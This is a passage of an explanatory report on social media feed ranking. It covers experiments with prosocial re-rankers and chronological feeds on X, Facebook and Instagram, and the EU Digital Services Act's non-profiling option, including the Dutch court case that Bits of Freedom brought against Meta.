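| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | **−0.064** | **−0.46** | **+0.36** | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | **−0.51** | +0.01 |
| Add News | **−0.044** | **−0.068** | **−0.38** | +0.19 | −0.04 |

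Only two rankers reduced polarisation significantly. "Add News" had the largest estimated effect but also did the most harm to people's experience. "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" reduced polarisation by almost as much without a significant loss in experience, which makes it the most promising of the five. But the estimates are too imprecise to show that any ranker reduced polarisation more than the others.

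The reported increase in time on X does not apply to all five rankers, since people with Diverse Approval spent half a minute less there each day. The average time figures for all five rankers are almost identical to those for the two bridging rankers alone (−0.37, +0.32 and −0.20 minutes). The statistical model may explain this, because it compares people who joined on the same date and have had an altered feed for the same number of days. In the pooled analysis, the researchers counted those days for the control group from the start of the bridging rankers, so most people with the three later rankers had no matching controls. A simple average of the five separate estimates for X is 0.13 minutes, less than half the reported figure.

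The pooled estimate also combines platforms. When the researchers left out everyone who had used X in the two weeks before treatment, the polarisation effect shrank to 0.015 standard deviations and was no longer significant. But when they left out only people who had used X for more than five minutes a week, the effect stayed at 0.027. The effect may depend on X, but the smaller samples make it hard to tell.

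### From assigned rankers to chosen ones

Neither experiment tested a tool that people had sought out themselves. The Challenge recruited mainly through market research firms and offered participants $10 plus a chance to win $500. Even with these incentives, few people installed the extension. According to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Experiment Launched! Project Midpoint Update*, of every 1,000 people who started the screening survey, about 300 qualified and said they were interested, 60 installed the extension, and 30 stayed. Recruitment cost more than $400,000, or over $40 for each person in the final sample.

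Nearly half of those who installed the extension removed it within a week, before it had re-ranked anyone's feed, since everyone kept the platform's own order for at least the first 14 days. Stray and colleagues suspect that many people were confused about when they would be paid. Once re-ranking began, people with altered feeds were about as likely as the control group to complete the surveys, so the slightly worse experience does not seem to have driven many away. But someone who installed a re-ranker for their own reasons would have no payment to keep them using it if it disappointed them.

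A ranker could have a larger or smaller effect on people who choose it than on people who are given it. A person who asked for more news might enjoy Add News more than someone who didn't know why their feed had changed. But the people most likely to install a tool against political hostility may already avoid such content, leaving the tool less to remove. Piccardi and colleagues excluded about a quarter of the people they screened because their feeds contained too little politics.

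Both extensions also worked only on computers. The Challenge admitted only people who said they did at least 30% of their social media use on a computer, but its extension recorded an average of about 8.5 minutes of use a day across the three sites. More than half of the participants said they spent over 90 minutes a day on social media. Most of what they saw was probably on phones or other platforms, where the rankers could not reorder it.

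For the public as a whole, low uptake would matter more than any of this. Suppose 1% of a platform's users installed a re-ranker, an unusually high share for an extension, and 31% of them still had it months later, as in the Challenge. If it reduced the thermometer gap by 1.5 degrees for those who kept it, the average reduction across all users would be 0.01 × 0.31 × 1.5, or about 0.005 degrees.

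Developers would also have to keep these tools running. The team behind the X experiment released its code for others to use (University of Washington, *Study shows feed reordering can lower partisan hostility without removing posts*, 2026). But the Challenge's tools failed at times even though it had paid engineers. For its first two weeks, Diverse Approval did not work for people who reached X through its old twitter.com address. In January, the program that rated new posts for Challenging Stereotypes failed for about 16 days, and users got old posts instead. A volunteer developer would face similar failures, and would probably have to pay for a server and a language model too.

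### If a whole platform changed its ranking

Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted one of these rankers for everyone. The change would reach phones, where people do most of their scrolling. Users who became less polarised might share less polarising posts, which would improve their friends' feeds. Journalists, politicians and other creators might also write more constructive posts if the ranking rewarded them.

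These are reasonable predictions, but the experiment could not test them. It altered the feeds of individuals scattered across three huge platforms, so their friends and the people they followed mostly carried on as before. Measuring the effects on creators and friends would require changing the feeds of whole groups of connected people, which *Reranking Social Media Feeds* says an extension cannot do. The predicted effect on phones is the most plausible of the three, but a text-based ranker would have less text to use in a phone feed full of videos without captions.

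Wider use could also make some things worse. If a platform rewarded posts that a language model rated as compassionate or fair-minded, creators would have a reason to write for the model, which might make its ratings less reliable. The small loss in user experience could grow if people had the altered feed on every device. Changing the ranking also doesn't always reduce polarisation. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram in 2020, including one that gave people a chronological feed, found no effect.

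The blog post also calls the effects of an algorithmic change "permanent, and potentially compounding", in contrast to one-off interventions such as a conversation with an opponent, which reduce polarisation by an average of 5.4 degrees before the effect wears off. A platform can keep a ranker running for as long as it wants, but the researchers did not survey people after removing the extension, so it is unknown whether the effect outlasts the altered feed. Three or four months is also too short to show that the effect grows.

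The argument for larger effects is mostly a reason for platforms to change their defaults, because a few users with an extension cannot give politicians a reason to write differently and have little influence on what their friends see. Several members of the team are now building GreenEarth, an open-source project that would let people on Bluesky and related apps choose from several prosocial feeds. It could provide the missing evidence on how many people choose such a feed without being paid and how long they keep it.

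## Experiments that switched users to a chronological feed

To offer a chronological feed, a platform only has to sort posts by time, so no browser extension or language model is needed. Researchers have tested the effects of chronological feeds in two large field experiments, one on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 and one on X in 2023. In both, the political opinions of people who were moved from the ranked feed to a chronological one changed little. In the X experiment, researchers also moved people from the chronological feed to the ranked one, and those people's political opinions changed.

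### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested the chronological feed around the 2020 US presidential election with 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users who had agreed to take part. From late September to late December, some saw the newest posts first, while a control group kept the default ranking.

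Meta researchers worked on the study with 17 academics. Outsiders can rarely change a platform's feed, so the partnership gave the academics unusual access, but it also meant they were studying Meta with its help. Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), an account from the university where Guess teaches, reports that Meta could reject a design only if it was illegal, infeasible or a threat to privacy, and that the lead academics had the final say over what they published.

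People with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on Facebook and Instagram and were less active there. Fortune (2023) reported that they spent more time on TikTok, YouTube and other sites instead, so their total scrolling fell by less than their use of Facebook or Instagram did.

The chronological feed showed people more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. On Facebook, it also showed them fewer uncivil posts and slurs, and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. The default ranking had apparently been limiting some kinds of bad content and promoting others.

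The researchers found no significant change in affective polarisation, how far apart people were on policy, political knowledge or other key attitudes. With samples this large they would probably have noticed a big shift, but three months is a short time to change how someone feels about a political party.

### The dispute over Meta's emergency changes

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that the default feed had changed during the experiment. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its ranking, which were meant to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. The control group therefore did not have Facebook's usual feed for part of the study. Guess and colleagues did not report the changes.

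The objection mainly concerns untrustworthy content. Guess and colleagues found that its share was 40.9% lower in Facebook's ranked feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset on the news links that Facebook users viewed. They found that the share of views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by around 24% after election day, 3 November, and stayed low until early March. They concluded that the emergency changes could account for a considerable part of the gap between the two feeds.

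Meta's changes probably do not account for the whole difference. Even if they had cut the untrustworthy share by 24% for the full three months, the ranked feed's share without them would have been 0.591 ÷ 0.76 = 0.78 times the chronological feed's, which is still 22% lower. The drop began almost six weeks into the experiment, so the remaining gap should be somewhat larger. This estimate is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, and a surge of false claims about the election may have hidden part of the effect of Meta's changes.

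Guess and colleagues had already acknowledged in their paper that the results might have differed if they had replaced the default with another ranking system. That caveat concerns the replacement feed, so it only partly answers Bagchi and colleagues' objection that the default itself was changing.

The emergency changes also make the results on attitudes harder to interpret. If the changes made the ranked feed less divisive than usual, a chronological feed might do better when compared with Facebook's ordinary ranking. Outsiders can't check this, because Meta hasn't published the timing and effects of most of the 63 changes. Bagchi and colleagues add that a platform could in principle improve its ranking whenever it knows researchers are watching, though they don't accuse Meta of doing so.

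The episode shows one drawback of opting out. A platform can use ranking to hold back false news, and a purely chronological feed lacks that protection. It is less clear how much protection the ranked feed offers in a normal month. Some Facebook employees have claimed that the company dropped the emergency safeguards for the sake of growth.

### X in 2023

In 2023, X users could choose between the ranked For You tab, which was the default, and a chronological Following tab. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues used these tabs to run an experiment without the company's help (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026).

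The polling firm YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. Before the experiment, 76% of them used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one. Such measures of uptake are rare, and 24% is high compared with the tiny share of users who install feed-hiding extensions. But the participants were fairly active users who belonged to a survey panel, so the share among all X users could be quite different.

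The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks between July and September. They paid $2.50 to those who used the assigned feed and came back for the final survey, and sent two reminders during the study. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 85% said they had used the assigned feed always or most of the time. Among the smaller number who ran a browser extension that recorded their setting, 89% were on their assigned feed.

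This was effectively two experiments, because 1,206 people had been using the chronological feed and 3,759 had been using the ranked feed. In both cases, some people stayed on the feed they had been using and others switched to the other feed. The table shows how each group answered at the end.

| | Chronological throughout | Switched algorithm on | Ranked throughout | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
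| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Average share of top priorities that were Republican ones | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Had no positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on raised an index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations (95% confidence interval: 0.03 to 0.25). It also moved users' answers on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (0.04 to 0.21). Users gave more priority to issues such as inflation, immigration and crime, and became more sympathetic to Russia's position on the war in Ukraine. The shift seems to have happened among Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly moved, although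 the sample was too small to test this reliably.

Switching the algorithm off had little effect. Engagement fell by 0.06 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant, and the index of political opinions moved by 0.02 in the conservative direction. This half of the experiment had three times as many participants as the half that switched the algorithm on, so a shortage of data can't explain the contrast between them. The reported p-value implies a confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to +0.06 for the change in opinions, which rules out a liberal shift nearly as large as the conservative shift from switching the algorithm on.

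Neither switch changed which party people identified with, how they felt about the other party, or their well-being. The result for affective polarisation on X in 2023 was therefore the same as on Facebook and Instagram in 2020. The new finding is that only one of the two switches changed opinions on particular issues. Guess and colleagues had tested only the equivalent of switching the algorithm off.

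### Why opinions did not switch back

Gauthier and colleagues propose that the ranked feed led some users to follow accounts they would not otherwise have seen. When those users later moved to the chronological feed, they still saw posts from those accounts, because a chronological feed shows whatever the followed accounts publish.

To see what the ranking promoted, the researchers used the extension to collect the first 100 posts each person would see in either feed.

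| | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Posts from political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Posts from entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Political posts | 46.5% | 50.2% |
| Conservative share of political posts | 31.3% | 34.2% |
| Average likes per post | 2,781 | 13,212 |

The ranked feed contained less than half as much news as the chronological feed, and more content from activists on both the left and the right. It had a modest conservative tilt, which Elon Musk may not have caused. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study that found Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content years before he bought the company.

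People who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists, but not liberal ones. As a result, after the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting. There had been no such difference beforehand. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the same kinds of accounts.

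Older evidence from deactivation experiments also fits this account. Deactivating Facebook in 2018 made people less polarised, and a deactivation experiment in 2020 may have reduced support for Trump, though that result did not meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Unlike changing the order of the feed, leaving a platform stops people from seeing the accounts they follow.

The University of St.Gallen's press release *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) says that the asymmetry is explained by the accounts users kept following. The paper says only that this helps explain it, which is closer to the evidence. The share of people following a conservative account was only 3.7 percentage points higher after the algorithm was switched on, which looks too small to explain the whole shift. People may also simply have kept the opinions they had formed, since someone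 who has made up their mind about the war in Ukraine can hold that opinion for seven weeks without seeing more posts about it.

The two starting groups also differed. X's default was the ranked feed, so people on the chronological feed had chosen it, and they were older, more educated and keener on news. Reweighting the groups to match on such characteristics did not change the results. But people who seek out a chronological feed may also want more control and react differently when somebody else changes their feed. The researchers couldn't measure traits like that, and they didn't switch the algorithm on and then off for the same people, which would have been the most direct test.

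### What the ranking adds to the same follow list

The audit by Milli and colleagues shows what Twitter's ranking did at a single moment, before any of these slower changes. In February 2023, the researchers asked people which tweets they wanted to see, what mood and politics each tweet expressed, and how it made them feel.

The ranked tweets were angrier than the chronological ones by 0.47 standard deviations, and by 0.75 among political tweets. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, by 0.24 each. After reading them, people felt worse about their political opponents (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08). Readers also reported more anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness, which suggests that the ranking favoured tweets that provoke a reaction of any kind.

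The feed that the researchers built from people's stated preferences had mostly dropped the other side's tweets. A variant that broke ties in favour of the less hostile tweet greatly reduced hostile content without filling the feed with tweets from the user's own side. A chronological feed can't do this because it sorts posts only by when they appeared.

Milli and colleagues measured how people felt about their opponents immediately after reading a particular tweet, whereas the two field experiments that found no effect on affective polarisation measured how people felt about the other party in general after weeks of ordinary use. The results therefore don't necessarily conflict. Irritation at a tweet may fade before people take the survey, and people scrolling through a real feed can skip tweets that annoy them. The re-ranking extensions did shift affective polarisation slightly, but they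 singled out hostile posts or promoted particular kinds of content, while sorting by time removes hostile posts only incidentally.

More recent evidence suggests that people's follow lists suit them fairly well. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American X users about their basic values, such as tradition, caring and independence, and used a language model to rate the values in posts from the accounts they followed. Those posts matched the users' values moderately well (average rank correlation 0.30), while the values that X's ranking tended to boost were negatively correlated with the users' own (−0.15).

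The mismatch was worse for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and a replication found a slight match for Republicans. Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies cause the mismatch. The posts people like and repost mostly fit their values, but people also reply to posts to argue, and X's ranking has at times weighted replies very heavily. A Democrat who argues with conservative posts may therefore be shown more conservative posts. The researchers have not tested this explanation experimentally.

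This is a point in favour of the Following feed, which shows posts from accounts that match people's values and leaves out the boost. The findings of Gauthier and colleagues complicate this slightly, because people may have found some of those accounts through the ranked feed. But people can discover an account through the ranking and still follow it because they agree with it.

### What people gain and lose by switching

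The most consistent effect of a chronological feed is that people use the platform less. Companies knew this from their own tests long before the academic experiments. According to *Bonsai*, Twitter kept one group of users on a chronological feed for years as a comparison, and by November 2021 this group was seeing about 38% fewer posts a day. The change on X in 2023 was much smaller, perhaps partly because Gauthier and colleagues asked people about their use instead of measuring it, and because people could return to the ranked feed at any time with one tap.

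An early internal test at Facebook also showed why many people don't enjoy the switch. Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) describes how a researcher at the company nearly turned off ranking for 0.05% of users in February 2018. Engagement dropped, posts from groups rose to the top, and people hid 50% more posts, but Facebook made more money from their scrolling. People may see more advertisements when they have to scroll further to find something interesting, though a company could hardly count on that revenue lasting if they gradually lost interest.

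In another internal document, published by Gizmodo, a Facebook employee wrote that people overwhelmingly preferred ranked feeds, and that use fell immediately wherever the company disabled ranking. But the employee also thought that ranking reduced the downside of "bad" friendships, meaning connections between people with few shared interests. If the software hides an acquaintance's dull posts, users have little reason not to add them as a friend. The employee believed this discouraged people from sharing personal things.

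There is good evidence that switching to a chronological feed reduces the time people spend on that app, although they may spend some of the time saved on another. On X in 2023, users who switched also saw much more news and somewhat less political activism. People worried about false news have less reason to switch on Facebook, where untrustworthy content became more common. There is no sign that switching makes people happier in general or friendlier to the other political party.

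### Opting out late

On a platform where ranking is the default, most people who opt out do so after months or years of using the ranked feed, and other users may never find the switch. By then, the ranking has influenced which friends they have added and which accounts they follow, and the chronological feed draws on that list.

This creates a political problem and a practical one. Gauthier and colleagues found the political problem on X, where leaving the ranked feed did not undo the opinions people held by then. The practical problem, which follows from the Facebook employee's argument, is that a list that worked well when software filtered it may be far too long for a feed that shows everything. That would help explain why people in the 2018 test hid so many posts. A disappointing week on the chronological feed may be due as much to the list as to the feed.

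The obvious remedy is for users to also prune the list of accounts they follow, or clear it and start again, as users of Unfollow Everything did on Facebook. This would probably make a chronological feed more pleasant, but neither field experiment tested whether it would also reverse the change in opinions.

The effects of the ranking may eventually wear off. X introduced its ranked feed in 2016 and made it the default, so many of the people using the chronological feed in 2023 had presumably used the ranked one before. If that earlier exposure had changed their opinions permanently, another seven weeks on the ranked feed should have made little difference, yet their opinions moved. Perhaps their opinions had drifted back during a long period on the chronological feed, or perhaps the 2023 ranking promoted different things. Seven weeks with the algorithm off would be too short to reveal a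 slow recovery.

The asymmetry makes it more important that a user's opt-out setting persists. The people whose opinions changed had chosen the chronological feed and then given it up for a small payment. A platform that returns users to the default feed without asking would move them in the same direction.

The evidence doesn't establish that new users should choose the chronological feed from the start, though doing so may be sensible. The experiment included only people who already used X often, as the sociology researcher Celia Díaz Catalán notes in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), a collection of expert reactions. New users who don't yet follow anyone also have an obvious use for recommendations. Walter Quattrociocchi, a professor at Sapienza University of Rome, argues on the same page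 that ranking for engagement might favour other political views in countries where different voices attract the most attention.

### If a whole platform switched

Milli and colleagues point out that posts written to suit the ranking can also appear in chronological feeds. A platform that dropped ranking for everyone would weaken the incentive to write such posts but create a new incentive to post as often as possible, because the newest post always comes first. Like the re-ranking experiments, these two experiments changed the feeds of scattered individuals, so they can't show which effect would matter more.

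*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates putting every user on a chronological feed. Retweets fall by an average of 1.5 per user, although they rise in about a third of the simulated months. Attention also spreads more evenly across the prominent accounts people already follow, instead of concentrating on those popular with similar users. Simulations depend heavily on their assumptions, and this one lets people see only prominent accounts they have retweeted before. It therefore leaves out new accounts they might discover, and discovery is one of the main things a ranked feed provides.

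If one platform switched all its users to a chronological feed, some would probably move to other platforms, as happened on a small scale in 2020. A company that relies on advertising therefore has little reason to switch first. If a law made all the large platforms switch, users would have fewer ranked feeds to move to, and total scrolling could fall by more than the experiments imply.

The payments are a further difficulty. Participants on X were paid to stay on their assigned feed, and about one in seven still admitted to not keeping to it most of the time. People who had to change feeds were also slightly more likely to drop out of the study (22.7%, against 20.9% of the others), although this could be due to chance. Without payment or reminders, many more would presumably return to the ranked feed, but neither experiment measured how many.

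## The European Union's non-profiling option and the Dutch case against Meta

Since 2023, users of the largest platforms in the European Union have had a legal right to a non-profiling option under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 regulation of online platforms. This option is a version of the feed whose content and order do not depend on a profile of the user. The platforms design it themselves, and in October 2025 a Dutch court found that Meta had made it too hard to find on parts of Facebook and Instagram and impossible to keep switched on.

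### What the Act requires

The strictest duties in the DSA apply to "very large online platforms", which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designates these platforms, which include Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube.

Article 38 requires these platforms to offer at least one option without profiling for every recommender system they run. A chronological home feed is therefore not enough for an app that also ranks short videos and comments, because each of those has its own recommender system.

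Article 27(3) requires platforms that offer several ways to order their content to let users select one and change their choice at any time. The control must be "directly and easily accessible" from the section of the app or site where the ordering happens. Other parts of Article 27 require platforms to explain the main factors that determine what people see.

Article 25 prohibits platforms from building interfaces that deceive or manipulate people, or that otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The Act's preamble calls such designs "dark patterns" and includes those that have this effect unintentionally. The law firm DLA Piper's *The Amsterdam court putting the DSA into practice* (2025) points out that smaller platforms do not have to offer a feed without profiling, but the rules on switches and deceptive design apply to them too.

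### What the text leaves open

The Act does not say which feed people should see first, so platforms can make the profiled feed the default, as Meta and YouTube both do. Most people keep the default, so this probably limits the option's effect more than any other gap in the Act.

The Act also sets few requirements for how good the alternative must be. It takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law, but according to *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026), researchers have no agreed test for when a system counts as profiling someone. A chronological feed of followed accounts uses personal data, since it needs the list of accounts, but it infers nothing from that list. Both sides in the Dutch case treated such a feed as free of profiling. A page of the most-watched videos in the country would presumably qualify as well, even though it ranks by engagement.

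The third gap concerns how long a choice must last. In April 2025, Bits of Freedom, Convocation Research + Design, EDRi and GFF complained to the Irish regulator about Meta. Their *Complaint against Meta Platforms* concedes that the Act does not expressly require platforms to let users make another feed their default. But it argues that the wording implies this, because to "select" something normally means to choose it once, and a right to change the selection at any time would be pointless if the app cancelled it at every restart. It also cites Article 25(3), which lets the Commission issue guidelines on interfaces that keep asking people to make a choice they have already made, and reversing that choice without asking seems worse.

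Platforms have tended to read the Act more narrowly. *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA*, by Reviglio and Fabbri, describes a "minimalist" interpretation under which Article 27 requires platforms only to make existing controls accessible, not to create any. Article 38 partly closes that loophole for very large platforms by making one option compulsory. The Commission could settle many of these questions with official guidance, but *Ineffective by design*, by Matteo Fabbri, notes that it had still not interpreted Article 27(3) in the summer of 2026.

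### How the platforms comply

The table shows how three of the platforms handled the option when campaigners examined them. The Facebook and Instagram entries describe the apps before Meta changed them for Dutch users in January 2026. The YouTube entry dates from February 2026.

| | What the user gets | How to reach it | Does the choice last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | A separate page of posts in time order, but no option for Reels (short videos) | Four taps on a phone or three clicks on a computer, through a menu item called "Feeds" | No |
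| Instagram | A "Following" feed in time order | Two taps on the home screen, though the Android app showed only the Instagram logo | No |
| YouTube | Suggestions beside a playing video, and an empty home page | Five steps on the website or seven in the Android app, by turning off watch history | Yes, with a permanent prompt to reverse it |

Meta's apps returned users to the profiled feed whenever they closed and reopened the app. Someone who opened Facebook on their phone ten times a day would have needed 40 taps a day to stay on the chronological page. Comments also went back to the profiled order under each new post. According to Bits of Freedom's summons, *Uittreksel voor het Centraal Register voor Collectieve Acties* (2025), users had to return to the profiled feed to read their direct messages.

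TikTok also lets people choose a non-personalised feed, as Reviglio and Fabbri's screenshots from October 2024 show. TikTok's auditors could not confirm that the feed responded properly to users' choices throughout the period they examined.

LinkedIn, another very large platform, has a simpler design. A control at the top of its feed offers "Most relevant first" or "Most recent first", and the app keeps the user's choice. Bits of Freedom also named X, Bluesky and the exercise app Strava as services with lasting settings, so Meta would have struggled to argue that such a setting was technically infeasible.

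### YouTube's empty home page

In March 2026, the campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi) challenged YouTube's non-profiling option before the Belgian regulator. According to EDRi's *Complaint Against Google Ireland Ltd* (2026), people can avoid profiling only by turning off YouTube History, the feature that lets them find videos they have already watched. Neither the account setup nor the settings menu mentions that turning it off also gives them a feed without profiling. The settings say that history is "paused" and warn that pausing it may limit personalised features across Google's services.

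People who get that far find a blank home page with a button for turning history back on, which takes two clicks. Suggestions still appear beside a playing video, and EDRi presumes that these don't use a profile. EDRi argues that YouTube breaks Article 38 because the home page has its own recommender system and no alternative to it. Google could answer that a page without recommendations has no recommender system to regulate, but that reasoning would let any platform meet its duty by switching the feed off.

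Some people would be pleased with the blank page. Hundreds of thousands have installed Unhook, which can produce much the same result. Others may want suggestions without a profile, or may want to keep their viewing history private, but YouTube gives all of these users the same single switch.

EDRi's strongest argument is against this bundling, because Google could store a list of watched videos without using it to recommend more. Its objection to the button seems weaker, because Article 27(3) requires a directly accessible control, and a button that restores recommendations is one. But EDRi is right that YouTube makes it far easier to turn recommendations back on than to turn them off.

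EDRi wants Google to put a menu beside the search bar, separate it from watch history and apply the user's choice on every device. It suggests filling the home page with hand-picked videos or the most-watched videos of the last hour, day or week. A page of the most-watched videos would favour whatever attracts the most clicks, so it would suit people who object to profiling better than people who object to engagement ranking.

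### What the auditors checked

The DSA also requires very large platforms to have an independent audit every year. Solarova and colleagues studied four reports from the first round, which covered August 2023 to June 2024. The accounting firm EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok.

On YouTube, EY changed the recommendation settings, compared the results before and after, and concluded that the settings had an influence, but it did not publish any measure of the size. For Facebook and Instagram, EY inspected each service and concluded, in nearly identical reports, that the control was available and directly and easily accessible. KPMG said it did not have enough evidence to tell whether TikTok's recommendations had changed appropriately throughout the period.

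The Dutch court later reached the opposite conclusion to EY about Facebook's home page. The interface had hardly changed in the meantime. Between July 2024 and March 2025, the complainants noticed only that Facebook had moved the "Feeds" box from the bottom of a menu to the top. EY and the court probably disagreed because they applied different tests. An auditor who knows that a control exists can find it and record it as present, but the court considered whether ordinary users would find it where they read posts.

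Solarova and colleagues trace the problem to methods from financial auditing. Auditors inspect documents, interview managers, and watch a procedure or repeat it themselves. These checks work well for a ledger, which changes only when somebody edits it, but recommender systems keep learning from new data, so a finding may no longer hold a month later. Auditors can also confirm that a non-profiling mode exists without being able to tell whether it stops profiling or only uses less data.

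The researchers also found that admitting uncertainty led to a worse audit result. TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG acknowledged the limits of its evidence, while other platforms passed despite similar gaps. Together with the risk that auditors come to depend financially on the companies they audit, this gives auditors a reason not to report their doubts.

Solarova and colleagues instead propose algorithmic auditing, in which researchers simulate users and observe how the system responds. To test compliance with Article 38, researchers could create one account that watches football and another that watches cookery, then turn on the non-profiling option for both. If the two accounts still received different suggestions, the platform would need to explain why. Such tests are useful partly because platforms' own descriptions can be wrong. An earlier study found that TikTok gave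 "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything.

These criticisms are based on the public versions of the reports, which leave out confidential annexes with technical details. They also concern only the first round, and later auditors may have done better.

### Bits of Freedom goes to court

Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, was one of the four organisations behind the Irish complaint. With a national election due on 29 October 2025, it decided not to wait for the regulator. It sent Meta a formal demand on 1 August. The lawyers met on 20 August but did not reach an agreement, and Bits of Freedom issued a summons on 8 September.

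The group used a fast-track procedure for urgent cases, in which a Dutch judge can order immediate measures before any full trial. Such a ruling is provisional, and a judge may decide differently at a later trial. The group sued on behalf of all Dutch users of the two apps, by its figures 9.9 million on Facebook and 8.2 million on Instagram.

Fabbri sorts its case into four complaints. The Amsterdam District Court ruled on 2 October.

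| Complaint | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The non-profiling option was hard to find | Upheld for some screens |
| The apps returned people to the profiled feed in each new session and when they moved between sections | Upheld |
| Users had no way to make a lasting choice | Upheld |
| The chronological version lacked essential functions | Not decided |

According to DLA Piper, the judge did not rule on the missing functions because the group had not asked for an order about them. Fabbri writes that the court agreed with the group's arguments, which is not quite right for this last one. The group's omission was serious because a feed that people must leave to read their messages is a poor alternative.

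### The order of October 2025

The judge assessed Meta's apps screen by screen. CADE's *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose* summarises the findings on whether people could reach the non-profiling option easily enough.

| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Home | No, because the chronological view was in a menu elsewhere | Yes on iPhones and the website, no on Android |
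| Reels | No, because there was no such option | No, because the switch was hidden or appeared only after a swipe |
| Comments | Yes | Yes |

Meta had pointed to Facebook's search page as an alternative for Reels. The court rejected this because searching for a video is different from having one recommended.

On persistence, the judge reasoned that people choose a non-profiled feed deliberately and do not give up that choice by later opening the Reels section. Making them choose again each time did not, in the judge's view, fit the wording of Article 27(3). The judge also found it to be a dark pattern under Article 25, because it caused "choice fatigue" and interfered with users' autonomy. The court considered this fatigue plausible without relying on a measurement of it, but the Article 27(3) argument would support the order even without the fatigue argument.

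Meta had two weeks to make users' choices last across sections and sessions, and to make the option easy to reach on the screens that had failed. It would owe Bits of Freedom €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million. The group had asked for €250,000 a day and a cap of €100 million. The judge also refused to make Meta label its feeds "Profiled", publish more about its ranking or tell users about the alternative in a pop-up window. The order applied only to Meta's Irish subsidiary, which runs the apps in Europe, and only to users in the Netherlands.

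The Dutch ruling did not require Meta to change the feed for users who do nothing. Agence Europe's *Dutch courts require Meta to offer a news feed* could easily suggest that it did, because it reported that Meta must offer "a default news feed option" without a personal algorithm. Golunova (2025), in *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right*, states more precisely that users gained the right to set a chronological feed as their own default.

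### Three months to change a setting

Meta had argued that any order should end with the election, and also that the changes would take six to twelve months. Fabbri finds the two arguments inconsistent. If the court had accepted both, the order would have expired long before the work was done, and Meta would never have had to change anything.

Meta appealed and asked for a suspension until 31 January 2026. It said the changes affected the core of its systems and needed privacy, security and technical checks, as well as approval from Apple and Google. Bits of Freedom replied that a temporary fix would be faster. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's suspension ruling, *ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2025:2886* (2025), gave Meta until 31 December. The judges thought a temporary fix would save little time and carry much greater risks. They issued the ruling on 28 October, the day before the election that had made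 the case urgent, so the changes came too late for the vote.

According to Meta, the new controls went live on 6 January 2026. The work took about three months, much longer than the two weeks the first judge had allowed but only half of Meta's own minimum estimate. Bits of Freedom reported that most Dutch users could now choose between Meta's profiled feed and a chronological feed of the accounts they follow.

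About 4% of users would not get the change until mid-March, because Meta was still looking for bugs. By the group's figures, 4% of Facebook's Dutch users alone would be nearly 400,000 people.

### The appeal ruling of 10 March 2026

One working day before the appeal hearing, Meta withdrew its objections to the finding that Facebook and Instagram had broken the DSA. It still disagreed with the finding but said it would contest it in a full trial instead. It continued to argue that the case was not urgent, particularly now that the election was over, and that two weeks had been too short. It also argued that Bits of Freedom had not consulted it properly on some points before suing.

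The Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) rejected the argument about urgency, holding that a claim to stop an ongoing breach of the DSA is urgent by nature because the breach affects people's freedom to gather information. It also found that the two sides had consulted each other enough. The court accepted that its earlier suspension had implied that two weeks was unrealistic, but this no longer mattered because Meta had been given more time.

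Bits of Freedom also argued that the small "v" beside "For You" in Instagram's iPhone app did not show clearly enough that another feed was available. The judges disagreed, because people commonly recognise that symbol as marking a drop-down menu. They also declined to consider the functions missing from the chronological version, since the group had still not added a claim about them.

The group did better on the penalty. The judges kept it at €100,000 a day but raised the cap from €5 million to €10 million, because the lower cap gave a company of Meta's wealth too little reason to comply. At that rate, Meta would reach the cap after 100 days instead of 50. The group had again asked for a cap of €100 million, which would have taken almost three years to reach.

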